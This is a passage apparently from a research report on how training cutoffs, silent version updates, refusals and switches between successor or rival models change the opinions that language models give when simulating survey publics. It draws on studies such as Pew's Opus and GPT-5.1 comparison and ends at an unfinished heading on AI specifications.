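| Missing data | Near 1 | Near 0 | Slope rises when the prompt includes recent news |
| Blend of periods | Well below 1 | Near 0 | Simulated figures resemble those from earlier years |
| Extrapolated trends | Near 1 | Above 0 while trends continue | Errors grow when a trend reverses |
| Old persona data | Low if the profiles stay the same | Low | Slope rises when the profiles include newer answers |

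A high slope before the cutoff could also come from memory. Verasight argues that tests on past results can't show whether a model is simulating opinion well or recalling results from its training data. A model that had memorised published polls would appear to follow opinion until its cutoff and then suddenly stop. Testing on survey results that were still unpublished at the cutoff would avoid this problem.

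A second model with a later cutoff would provide another check. If the cutoff causes the errors, that model's errors should start to grow later. If both models get worse at the same survey, the survey itself is the more likely cause, for example because its wording or respondents changed.

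## How much minor updates to one model change the answers

Comparing a model with people at several dates works only if the same model answered every time. The version behind a model's alias and the software around the model can change without notice, so the answers may change even though the researcher believes the model is the same.

Two direct tests of how minor updates affect personas used versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023 and early 2024. More recent evidence comes from default answers and refusals, so it shows that updates still change models, but not how much they would change a simulated public's answers.

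### Telling an update from random variation

Because answers vary from run to run, researchers can show that an update had an effect only if they know how often each version gives different answers to the same question. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured this for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. They used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the survey collection that Santurkar and colleagues assembled. They assigned no personas, so the answers show default opinions, and they set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation.

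GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed between the two. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version, and 7.0% for the June version.

A short calculation separates the update from the randomness. Suppose the March version picks option k with probability rₖ and the June version picks it with probability sₖ. Two runs of the March version disagree with probability 1 − Σ rₖ², and a March run disagrees with a June run with probability 1 − Σ rₖsₖ. Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the rate between versions leaves

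½ Σ (rₖ − sₖ)²

This measure is zero if the two versions have the same probability of giving each answer. Averaged over all the questions, it is 27 − (2.8 + 7.0)/2, or about 22 percentage points. The update therefore had as much effect as completely changing the answer to 22% of the questions, although it may have caused smaller shifts on more of them.

The total for a simulated public could change much less than that, because personas' switches in opposite directions cancel out. Something similar happened when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions from a US medical licensing exam. Between March and June, 12.2% of its answers changed, but its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, because the new version corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

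The three-month comparison that Verasight cites in its criticism of simulated respondents used personas that a team of political scientists built from people who had taken the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each persona's feelings towards groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The team ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI upgraded the default version of the model on 25 June, between the second and third runs. The real respondents' details were the same in every run, so changes in the public could not have affected the results.

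The team fitted a line to predict the June ratings from the April ones. Its slope was 0.93, so a rating ten points above the average in April was typically 9.3 points above it in June. Random variation alone produces a slope below 1, because an unusually warm rating in one run is partly luck and tends to be less extreme in the next. If each rating is the sum of a stable part and random noise,

slope = Var(stable part) / [Var(stable part) + Var(noise)]

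and noise making up 7% of the variance would be enough to give 0.93. The team checked this by drawing random samples from the April data, and found no statistically significant difference between the June result and what chance would produce.

In the July run, the coldest ratings rose substantially and the warmest fell by a smaller amount, so the simulated public moved towards the middle of the scale.

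The team could not determine why, because it did not know what OpenAI had changed. Further post-training might have discouraged the model from expressing very cold feelings towards any group, or OpenAI might have added new training text.

### When groups move by different amounts

A shift towards the middle also makes groups seem closer together. Suppose simulated Democrats rate their own party at 85 and the Republican Party at 15, and after an update they rate them at 80 and 30. The gap falls from 70 points to 50. A researcher who uses this gap to track hostility between the parties would report a large drop, even though only the model had changed.

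Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, tested whether updates affect groups differently. They compared a neutral prompt with simple personas that told the model only to answer as a man or as a woman. The model rated 160 claims of the kind fact-checkers handle on how likely each was to harm some demographic groups more than others, from 1 (not at all likely) to 6 (extremely likely). Neumann and colleagues ran the test at temperature zero on three snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, dated 13 June 2023, 6 November 2023 and 25 January 2024.

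For each topic and type of persona, they calculated the average change in the ratings:

L = (1/N) Σ [μ_new(cᵢ) − μ_old(cᵢ)]

Here N is the number of claims on the topic, and μ_old(cᵢ) and μ_new(cᵢ) are the average ratings that the two snapshots gave claim cᵢ. To test whether chance could explain the result, Neumann and colleagues pooled both snapshots' ratings of each claim, drew two new sets from the pool at random and recalculated L. They repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often the random value was further from zero than the real one.

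On claims about abortion, the simulated men's ratings moved by 1.25 points between June and November 2023, a quarter of the scale's range. The simulated women's ratings moved by 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. Neither group's ratings changed significantly between November and January, so two updates to the same model can have very different effects.

On illegal immigration, men's ratings rose by 0.39 between the first and third snapshots, while women's fell by 1.05. Ratings changed even on harmless statements with an obvious answer, such as "A circle is round", by 0.51 for women and 0.19 for men over the same period.

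An update that shifts groups' ratings by different amounts is harder to correct than one that shifts them all equally. If every group's rating rises by the same amount, the differences between groups stay the same, and one human benchmark for the whole public is enough to correct the results. If group A's rating moves by Δ_A and group B's by Δ_B, the gap between them changes by Δ_A − Δ_B, and correcting the overall rating does not fix that gap.

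If both groups' abortion ratings rose and the public is half men and half women, the overall average rises by (1.25 + 0.11)/2, or 0.68 points. Subtracting 0.68 from everyone's rating restores the old average but leaves men 0.57 points above their old rating and women 0.57 below theirs, so the gap between them is still 1.14 points away from its old value. A researcher would need separate human answers from men and women to correct the gap.

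Restoring the old gap would help only if it had been accurate. Neumann and colleagues also had 27 crowd workers rate the claims, and compared the simulated gap between women and men with the gap among these workers. Positive figures in the table mean the model exaggerated the gap, and negative figures mean it understated the gap.

| Topic | June 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
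| Abortion | +1.14 | +0.10 | +0.32 |
| Black Americans | +0.88 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| Illegal immigration | +0.56 | −0.56 | −0.37 |
| LGBTQ issues | +0.51 | −0.72 | −0.15 |

The first snapshot exaggerated the difference on all four topics. The November update nearly removed the error on abortion and on Black Americans, but on the other two it replaced an exaggeration with an understatement of similar or greater size. Twenty-seven people are a weak benchmark, and these figures come from a separate test that doesn't exactly match the movements described above. They still show the limits of a stability check, because a researcher who rejected the November snapshot for changing its answers would have gone back to a version that was further from these people on abortion and no closer on illegal immigration.

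### Changes without a known cause

Chen and colleagues and Neumann and colleagues compared dated snapshots, so they knew when the model had changed. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, did not always know when the models they followed through the 2024 US presidential campaign had changed. They put the same 573 questions about the election, each in 22 wordings (12,606 prompts), to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November. Some wordings began with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat", which described the user and did not tell the model to play a Democrat, so the study measured default answers. Parikh and colleagues later used these data to study the candidates' favourability.

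Most of the answers were free text, which is hard to compare directly, so Cen and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. They measured how far each day's answer was from the model's average answer to the same question. If the distance jumped and stayed at its new level, there had probably been a lasting change.

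Cen and colleagues found such steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October step appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with a known update, when OpenAI switched the name GPT-4o from a snapshot dated May 2024 to one dated August. They found no explanation for the other two.

The September steps are puzzling because they affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had requested as a dated snapshot. The step on 3 September also appeared in several of OpenAI's models, and two competing companies are unlikely to have updated so many models on the same day. A change in the researchers' set-up could explain the coincidence. The study's version of the Perplexity model changed on 3 September, but Cen and colleagues don't say whether anything else did.

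The study included questions whose answers should not depend on the campaign, such as how US elections work, to help separate changes in the model from changes in the news. News cannot explain changes in models without web access. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions about the campaign changed abruptly on 24 September, even when the model had no web access, while its answers to the other questions did not. An adjustment to election safeguards might produce that pattern, but the data can't confirm it.

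The steps were also small in substance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict the vote by gender both before and after 3 September, in slightly different words. A change like this alters an embedding but might not alter the answers to a multiple-choice survey. The web-connected version of GPT-4o showed another step in mid-October, probably because of the study's limit on answer length, since more of the answers were cut off.

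Some answers varied from day to day without any lasting change, although Cen and colleagues had set the temperature to zero and the models had no web access. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied most, and Claude 3 Haiku's varied much less. When asked about recent stories that might affect President Biden's chances, Gemini once wrote about his son's business dealings and on a later date about classified documents and his age. A researcher who compared Gemini's answers on only two days could easily have mistaken this variation for the effect of an update.

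Chatbots were still changing without clear notice in autumn 2026. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days from 13 September. The chatbots scored 40 actions by recent presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States. The chatbots had no personas, so the scores are default judgements, and they concern the effects of policies more than approval of them.

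For the Gemini and Claude set-ups, two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action. Answers 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62. Part of the increase probably came from the order of the actions, which Vasilyev changed each day but kept the same for both runs on a given day. The judgements were therefore fairly stable over the month, and Vasilyev concludes that they are robust.

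The averages do not show three changes that a user would have had trouble noticing. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave neutral scores much more often. At one of its two effort settings, it scored 8.0% of actions as zero on those days, compared with 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. At the other setting, the shares were 14.3% and 2.5%. The scores returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev found no documented change to explain this.

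Vasilyev identified those five days by looking at the results, which can make a chance pattern look convincing. A fairer test compares all the days before the release with all the days from then on. The differences were still statistically significant on 11 of 12 measures.

On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its training cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, wrote longer comments and predicted slightly smaller benefits from a set of hypothetical reforms. A model's statement about its own cutoff is unreliable, but the other changes appeared on the same days, which suggests that a different model or configuration was answering under the same name.

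The largest lasting change came when the French company Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service on 27 September. The most visible difference that day was a renamed private-chat option. The chatbot's average confidence in its scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and the average size of the scores, ignoring their sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Confidence was lower on every day after the change than on any day before it.

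These were consumer chat services, where the company chooses the model version, the standing instructions and whether the model uses web search. Researchers who request a pinned snapshot through a developer interface have much more control. The results matter mainly to anyone who runs personas through a chat window, where surveys on 21 and 22 September could have used noticeably different versions of Opus 5.

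### Refusals as a source of change

An update can also change a simulated result by making the model refuse some questions. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of the survey questions (about 1,470) in March 2023 but only 22.1% (333) in June. In March, it answered a question about the future importance of the United States in the world by predicting a decline. In June, it called the question subjective and replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

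These were default opinions, and a model may answer more readily when it plays a person. Refusals can distort a simulated public even at much lower rates, though, if they affect some personas more than others. Suppose a public has 500 Democratic and 500 Republican personas, and 10% of the Democrats and 90% of the Republicans approve of the president. Overall approval is 50%. An update then makes the model refuse to answer for 40% of the Republicans, chosen at random. The remaining 300 include 270 who approve, so the result becomes

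(50 + 270)/(500 + 300) = 40%

Approval appears to have fallen by ten points, although no persona has changed its answer. Weighting the remaining Republicans up to half of the public restores the 50%. But if the model refuses to answer only as Republicans who would have approved, 250 of the remaining 300 approve. The weighted result is then about 47%, because weighting by party can't correct for refusals that depend on the answer.

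*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) provides some evidence that refusals can be uneven in this way. It compares xAI's Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July on the same conversations, and finds that they differed in which users they gave a position to. This is only a parallel, because the political identities belonged to users, not personas, and xAI had openly replaced one model with another.

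*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a project that tracks refusals over time. It sends models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social and political topics and tells them to repeat it. The test doesn't use personas or ask for opinions, but it shows which subjects a model avoids. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model.

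In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) report that refusal rates for particular subjects changed without an announcement. GPT-4.1 refused substantially more text about Israel in August 2025. GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication in early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on the subject, but its refusals on abortion soon returned to their usual level. Metaxa and Engler accept that the timing doesn't prove that political events caused either change.

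The measurement also has problems. In the first run with GPT-4.1, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text, so from 15 August Dai and colleagues shortened the text after such a refusal and tried again. Retrying should lower the refusal rate, so it doesn't explain an increase, but it makes results from before and after that date harder to compare. Their software also recognises refusals mostly by set phrases, such as "I can't repeat", so it could miss some if an update changed the wording.

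Changes in format can look like refusals too. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to put a yes or no answer in square brackets, the March version followed the instruction 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer. A survey program that accepted only lower-case answers would have discarded almost all of the June version's replies. Storing the raw answers lets a researcher discover this and recover the data.

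Neumann and colleagues describe a possibility they call implicit refusal, in which the model answers every question but avoids showing any disagreement between men and women. The response rate stays at 100%, so only a check on the differences between groups would reveal it.

### Continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that occasional tests are not enough, because researchers can't find out later how a model would have answered a question that nobody asked at the time. They want independent researchers to put the same questions to models daily or weekly and keep the answers. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, also see a need for long-term monitoring, after finding that biases persisted and changed form across updates.

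Some changes last only a few days, so infrequent checks can miss them. Claude Opus 5 behaved unusually on five days of one week. A weekly check on a random day of the week would have had a five in seven chance of falling on one of those days, while a single check on a random day of the 30-day study would have had a one in six chance.

Slow changes take longer to detect. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) tracked how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered politically relevant questions based on real changes in regulation. According to Vasilyev's summary, the answers drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged over 36 weeks of weekly questions, often when a company released a new model. These were again default answers, and random variation between two neighbouring weeks could easily hide a drift that small.

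A researcher could monitor a simulated public by asking a fixed set of personas the same questions at regular intervals, with several runs each time to measure random variation. They would need to record the gaps between groups and each group's refusal rate, since both can change while the total stays the same. It would also help to include a few questions with obvious answers, like the ones Neumann and colleagues used, because a change in those answers is hard to attribute to public opinion.

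Researchers could run an open-weight model on their own computers as a control. If its answers jump on the same day as a hosted model's, the likely cause is the researchers' own software. Such a control might have shown whether the companies or the study caused the jump on 3 September 2024.

Weekly runs can be inexpensive. Cen and colleagues sent OpenAI's models about 2.5 million requests for roughly $17,200, including free credits, or about 0.7 cents per request. At that price, a weekly run that asks 1,000 personas 20 questions each would cost about $140, although longer prompts or a more expensive model would cost more.

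Monitoring is useful for showing when results change, but checking whether the new results are more accurate requires human answers. A researcher who sees simulated support for a policy jump overnight can stop treating the results as one continuous series and spend the human interview budget on the questions and groups whose results changed.

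## How much a successor or rival model changes the answers

When a company retires a snapshot, researchers running a simulated public on it have to move to a successor or to another company's model. They know when the change happens, but not how far the new answers will differ from the old ones. Pew Research Center tested this with two rival models, using Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to simulate the same 6,700 respondents to its January 2026 survey.

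### Two models playing the same people

Pew Research Center puts the average error at 11.4 points for Opus and 13.3 for GPT-5.1. Going by those figures alone, a researcher might treat the two models as roughly interchangeable. The answers to particular questions show why that would be a mistake:

| | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
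| Their side in politics has been losing more often than winning | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Approve of President Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters only) | 65% | 46% | 88% |

Opus missed by one point on dissatisfaction with the country and by 31 points on belief in clear solutions. GPT-5.1 missed by 31 points on the first question and one point on the second. Both models therefore have an average error of 16 points over the two questions, but a researcher who switched from Opus to GPT-5.1 between surveys would report that dissatisfaction had risen by 30 points and belief in clear solutions by 32.

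An average error doesn't record which questions a model got wrong, or in which direction. If two models have average errors e₁ and e₂ on the same questions, all that follows is

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ average gap between the models' answers ≤ e₁ + e₂

The average gap between Opus's and GPT-5.1's answers could be anywhere from 1.9 to 24.7 points. It is small if the models make the same mistakes, and large if they make opposite mistakes or go wrong on different questions. Pew found that the questions on which GPT-5.1 came closest to the public were almost entirely different from those on which Opus did better, so the gap is probably well above the minimum. No subject stood out as a strength of either model, so a researcher couldn't use one for the economy and the other for foreign affairs.

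Even a correct total can contain errors that cancel out. Opus was only two points off on whether abortion should be legal, but it had 13% of respondents wanting abortion legal in all cases, compared with 23% of real people, and 0% wanting it illegal in all cases, compared with 11%. GPT-5.1 had a slight majority against legal abortion. A news report based on the Opus simulation would describe a country that supports legal abortion, while one based on GPT-5.1 would describe an evenly divided country.

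Trump's voters show the opposite pattern, with similar totals from the two models but different details. Among real people who voted for him in 2024, 84% approved of him, compared with 99% of Opus's simulated voters and 97% of GPT-5.1's. But Opus divided these voters almost evenly between strong and mild approval, while GPT-5.1 made nearly all of them strong supporters. The models differed even more on Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Among real Republicans, 74% had a favourable view of him, as did 85% of Opus's simulated Republicans, but 63% of GPT-5.1's had an unfavourable view.

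GPT-5.1 tended to choose answers at the ends of a scale, such as "extremely" or "not at all", while Opus tended to choose the middle ones. Nearly all of both models' simulated respondents were concerned about the price of petrol, when the real share was 68%, but most of GPT-5.1's were very concerned and most of Opus's only somewhat. A monthly tracker of people who are "very concerned" would therefore change sharply after a switch between the models, while a tracker of everyone who is concerned would hardly move. Merging answer options makes a series less sensitive to the choice of model but loses information about how strongly people feel. It can't help with a question that only asks whether people are satisfied or dissatisfied.

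The comparison used only one survey and one way of building personas. Pew had also used the January survey to try out its set-up, so different instructions might have suited GPT-5.1 better. But a researcher who replaces a retired model usually keeps the old instructions, so the comparison resembles what happens in practice.

### Whether a newer model is a better one

Newer models do better on most tests of general ability, but they may not simulate people better. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* reasonably argues that findings from 2023 need not hold for current models, because the models have changed so much. In its own tests, however, the simulated opinions still varied too little.

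Comparisons of many models show large differences but no steady improvement. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, simulated the answers of respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 17,000 Americans, on 30 policy questions. They chose a survey old enough for every model's training data to cover it, which largely rules out outdated training data as the cause of the differences. Their draft is unfinished, and the abstract gives the number of models as 18 while the tables list about 30.

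The average error in simulated support for a policy ranged from 8 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 for Tulu 3, a small open-weight model. The later Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 9 points. GPT-5 mini's was 14, compared with 10 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of GPT-5 and so not a direct successor.

The results for each party show that a change of model can move the error from one group to another. These are the median errors across the 30 questions:

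| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 points | 11 points | 29 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 11 points | 21 points | 19 points |

GPT-5 mini was ten points better on Republicans and about ten points worse on independents. Whether this is an improvement depends on which group the researcher is studying and which measure of success they use. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, did best at placing respondents on a left–right scale, but its average error in policy support was 15 points, nearly twice that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

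A fairer test of updates compares releases of the same size from one family. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) compared three Llama releases of 70 billion parameters each in September 2026. They gave each persona one real person's word-for-word answers to a psychological questionnaire, such as one on personality, and had the model fill in a different questionnaire as that person. They did this for 40 people per pair of questionnaires.

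Scores on two such questionnaires are often related. People who score high on one may tend to score high on the other, or low. Lee and Wang checked whether the simulated answers reproduced the correlation found among 2,058 real people, first in direction and then in size:

| Release | Correlations in the right direction | Average error in the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 92.9% | 0.38 |
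| Llama 3.1 | 92.9% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 | 71.4% | 0.40 |

The newest release did worst on both measures. However, the test used only 14 pairs of questionnaires, so the percentages stand for 13, 13 and 10 correct pairs. The strongest evidence of a decline these counts could give is three pairs going from right to wrong and none going the other way. Even then, if updates changed pairs at random, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Lee and Wang note that another model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 71.4% on these 14 pairs but 82.7% on a set of 139. They treat the ranking as indicative only and conclude that researchers should check whether a new release is better rather than assume it is.

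Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's October 2026 audit, *Probable but Not Valid*, covers many more releases. They gave 47 language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and 68 questions those employees had answered about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. They scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 against all 263 survey respondents.

Half of the score measures how well the sample reproduces the answers to each question and the correlations between questions. The rest covers the consistency of related answers, the differences between demographic groups, and a "mediation" effect, which is how far attitudes to change are linked to performance through engagement. The real answers of the same 100 people score 0.89. The mediation effect is very noisy in samples this small, so the last column of the table leaves it out:

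| Product line | Earlier release | Newest release | Change | Change without mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.8: 0.74 | 5.5: 0.61 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| OpenAI's main models | GPT-5.5: 0.61 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.51 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Kimi | K2.7 Code: 0.80 | K3: 0.64 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5: 0.74 | 5.5: 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GLM | 5.2: 0.64 | 5.3: 0.70 | +0.06 | −0.04 |

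The newest release scored lower in eight of ten product lines, the same in one and higher in one. Five of the eight drops were larger than random variation would explain, but the one gain was not. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked last of the 47 models.

The evidence that newer models did worse overall is stronger than the evidence for the size of any one drop. Nearly all of Claude Opus's drop came from the mediation effect, while OpenAI's models still dropped without it. In three of the ten model lines, the newer model was also a different size or tier. Without those three, five of the six lines whose results changed got worse, but chance could produce that result. The questions concern attitudes to work in one country, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe their comparison of older and newer models as exploratory.

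A successor can also change almost none of the answers. The audit included two versions of Decider, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text, and 98% of their rounded answers were the same. Readers can therefore infer little from a version number about how much a simulated public will change.

More capable models also don't fix the mismatch between simulated and real people's combinations of answers, which comparisons of single questions can miss. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whether the simulated combinations covered the real ones. Every language model did worse than a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that generates artificial respondents from real survey data while preserving the correlations between questions. This held across model tiers and levels of reasoning effort.

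### Why successors differ

Differences in training data are one reason models give different answers. A study in *Nature*, described by UC San Diego, found that government-coordinated media appear in training data and can influence how chatbots answer political questions. Chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found similar patterns across 37 countries with varying levels of media control. These were default answers, given without personas, but personas draw on the same text. A successor trained on a different mix of sources could therefore portray the same group differently, even if both models have the same cutoff.

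Model size also affects the range of answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle et al., 2025) tested seven open models on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, while the models played 200,000 personas. Llama 3.1's personas covered about 35% of the possible political positions in the 8-billion-parameter version and 49% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Larger models also reacted more strongly to explicit ideological descriptions. A researcher who moves to a smaller, cheaper successor may therefore get a narrower range of opinion. The version update examined in the study had little effect on the range, which again suggests that some updates matter much less than others.

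The best evidence on post-training comes from the three pairs of models that Grief-Albert and colleagues compared. The models answered 59 economic questions in free text as members of six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options. The table shows how far apart the groups were in each base model (the version without post-training) and in its post-trained counterpart:

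| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 69% of the real distance | 224% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 66% | 201% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 70% | 206% |

If two groups really differ by 20 points, a base model would typically show a gap of about 14 points and a post-trained model a gap of about 40. A researcher who switched from the base model to the post-trained one would see simulated polarisation almost triple. The base models also ranked the distances between groups more accurately. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 after post-training.

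One possible explanation is that a post-trained model has learned to be a single character, the helpful assistant, and plays a Democrat or a Protestant only as that assistant would, which would make its replies less varied. In these tests, the wording of the post-trained models' replies was 8 to 14 times as repetitive as that of the base models. But Grief-Albert and colleagues can't rule out the simpler explanation that post-training makes output less varied without creating any such character.

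Most updates replace one post-trained model with another, so the change will usually be smaller than in these pairs. Researchers can't test the leading commercial models this way, because the companies don't release the base versions. Post-training doesn't push every model in the same direction. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, newer models' answers had 46% of the spread of human answers, compared with 56% for older models. The researchers suggest that post-training may favour moderate answers, but they didn't test this explanation, and in Pew's survey GPT-5.1 preferred extreme answers.

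Reduced variety can also make a small difference between models look enormous. In the random-answer tests by Jang and colleagues, a post-trained model gave a single answer in over 94% of calls, and three model families showed the same weakness. A model that always gives a persona's most probable answer turns the simulated share for a yes-or-no question into

q = Σ wᵢ · [1 if P(view | personaᵢ) > 0.5, otherwise 0]

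Suppose every persona in a simulated public has a 0.55 probability of expressing dissatisfaction in one model and 0.45 in its successor. If the models draw answers at random according to those probabilities, the dissatisfied share falls from about 55% to 45%, but it falls from 100% to 0% if they always give the more probable answer. Personas in real simulations differ, so totals seldom change that much, but always giving the more probable answer could help explain why GPT-5.1 produced 100% dissatisfaction.

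### Changes in a model's own opinions

Much of the research on successive models measures their default political views, without personas. According to Gizmodo, researchers at Peking University and Renmin University found in *“Turning right”?* (2025) that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave more right-leaning answers to the Political Compass Test than older ones, though still left of centre. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* reports a similar shift from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. *Changing Tunes* found a slight drift to the right over 36 weeks, which was larger for some topics and models.

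Switching to a different company's chatbot can change the answers more than waiting for an update. In Vasilyev's month of tests, different chatbots' scores for the same presidential action on the same day typically differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Most of the chatbots' own scores changed by less than that in 25 days. Two chatbots gave scores with opposite signs only about 4% of the time, so they mostly disagreed about the size of an effect rather than its direction.

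None of these shifts has to appear in a simulated public. As a simplification, treat a model's default answer as a blend of the answers it would give as members of different groups:

default = Σ π_g · P(view | group g)

Here π_g is the weight the model implicitly gives group g when it has no assigned persona. Suppose the model supports a policy with probability 80% as a left-wing person and 20% as a right-wing one, and its default weights are 75% left and 25% right. Its default probability of support is then 65%. If an update changes the weights to 60% left and 40% right, the default falls to 56%, but both personas answer as before. A simulated public built from these personas wouldn't change, because the researcher sets the group weights.

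The opposite can also happen. If the next update moves the left-wing persona to 90% and the right-wing one to 5% but leaves the default at 56%, the gap between the groups grows from 60 points to 85. A test of the model's own opinions would show no change, even though the simulated public had become far more polarised.

A model keeps some of its default political lean when it plays other people. Bernardelle and colleagues found that most personas still landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. For this reason, *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* tests a model's own views separately from its ability to play liberals and conservatives.

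### Choosing a model after seeing the results

If simulated publics differ from model to model, a researcher can try several models and report the one that gives the most convenient answer. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because switching to a newer or more expensive model seems reasonable after an implausible first result, but few people would switch after a result they expected.

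Trying several models can greatly increase a campaign group's chance of getting the result it wants. Suppose 45% of people support a policy, and models' errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 12 points. Any one model then has about a 34% chance of showing majority support. If the group tries five models with independent errors, the chance that at least one shows a majority is 1 − 0.66⁵, or about 87%. Models often share errors, which lowers this figure, but the group would still have a better chance than with one model chosen in advance.

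In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins measured how much researchers' choices can change simulated results. He varied the model, its randomness or reasoning settings, the persona details and the way of presenting the questions, and used each of the 252 combinations to simulate the same 85 people's answers about racial preferences and about whether the world is just. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.26 among the real people but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations, so a researcher could have reported a positive link, a negative link or none.

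The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them into two halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as the simulated correlation differed from the one in a human half. His second study is more reliable because it used 500 people. It repeated part of the original GPT-3 research, which tested how well simulated answers reproduce the links between traits such as age, party and churchgoing. The correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the combination. The best combination used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Cummins found no general advantage for newer models in either study.

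Researchers make many choices besides which model to use, and some of these can also change the answers. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same details about 200 people in 100 different orders, and support on one abortion question ranged from 21% to 41%. Comparisons between models therefore need identical prompts. Otherwise, an effect of the prompt could be mistaken for a difference between models.

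Choosing the model that best matches a human benchmark is better than choosing by preference, but it can still mislead. Cummins picked the best combination on half of the people in each study and tested it on the other half. With 85 people, the winner's correlation was close to the human one in the first half (0.169 against 0.165) but far from it in the second (−0.02 against 0.357). With 500 people, the winner's match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A model can match a small benchmark by chance, so it should be tested on different people from those used to choose it.

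Like Argyle and colleagues, Cummins wants researchers to set their standard of success in advance. He also recommends listing the reasonable combinations of choices and reporting all the results. A specification curve shows the results in one chart, ordered from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. For a simulated public that has to change models, the list would include the old model while it is still available, its successor, and models from other companies.

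The true figure can fall outside the range of the models' results, so that range can't be used as a margin of error. In Pew's survey, the two simulations put Trump's approval among his voters at 97% and 99%, both at least 13 points too high. Averaging the results doesn't solve the problem either. The averages are 85% for dissatisfaction with the country and 41% for belief in clear solutions, each about 15 points from the truth, although one of the models was almost exactly right on each question.

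Reporting results from several models is most useful for finding conclusions that depend on the choice of model. Opus's simulated public had a majority in favour of legal abortion, while GPT-5.1's had a slight majority against. A researcher who ran only one model would have reported its majority with no sign of a problem. Comparing the two shows that the simulation couldn't settle the question and that answering it required human interviews.

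## What this means for AI specifications drawn from simulated panels

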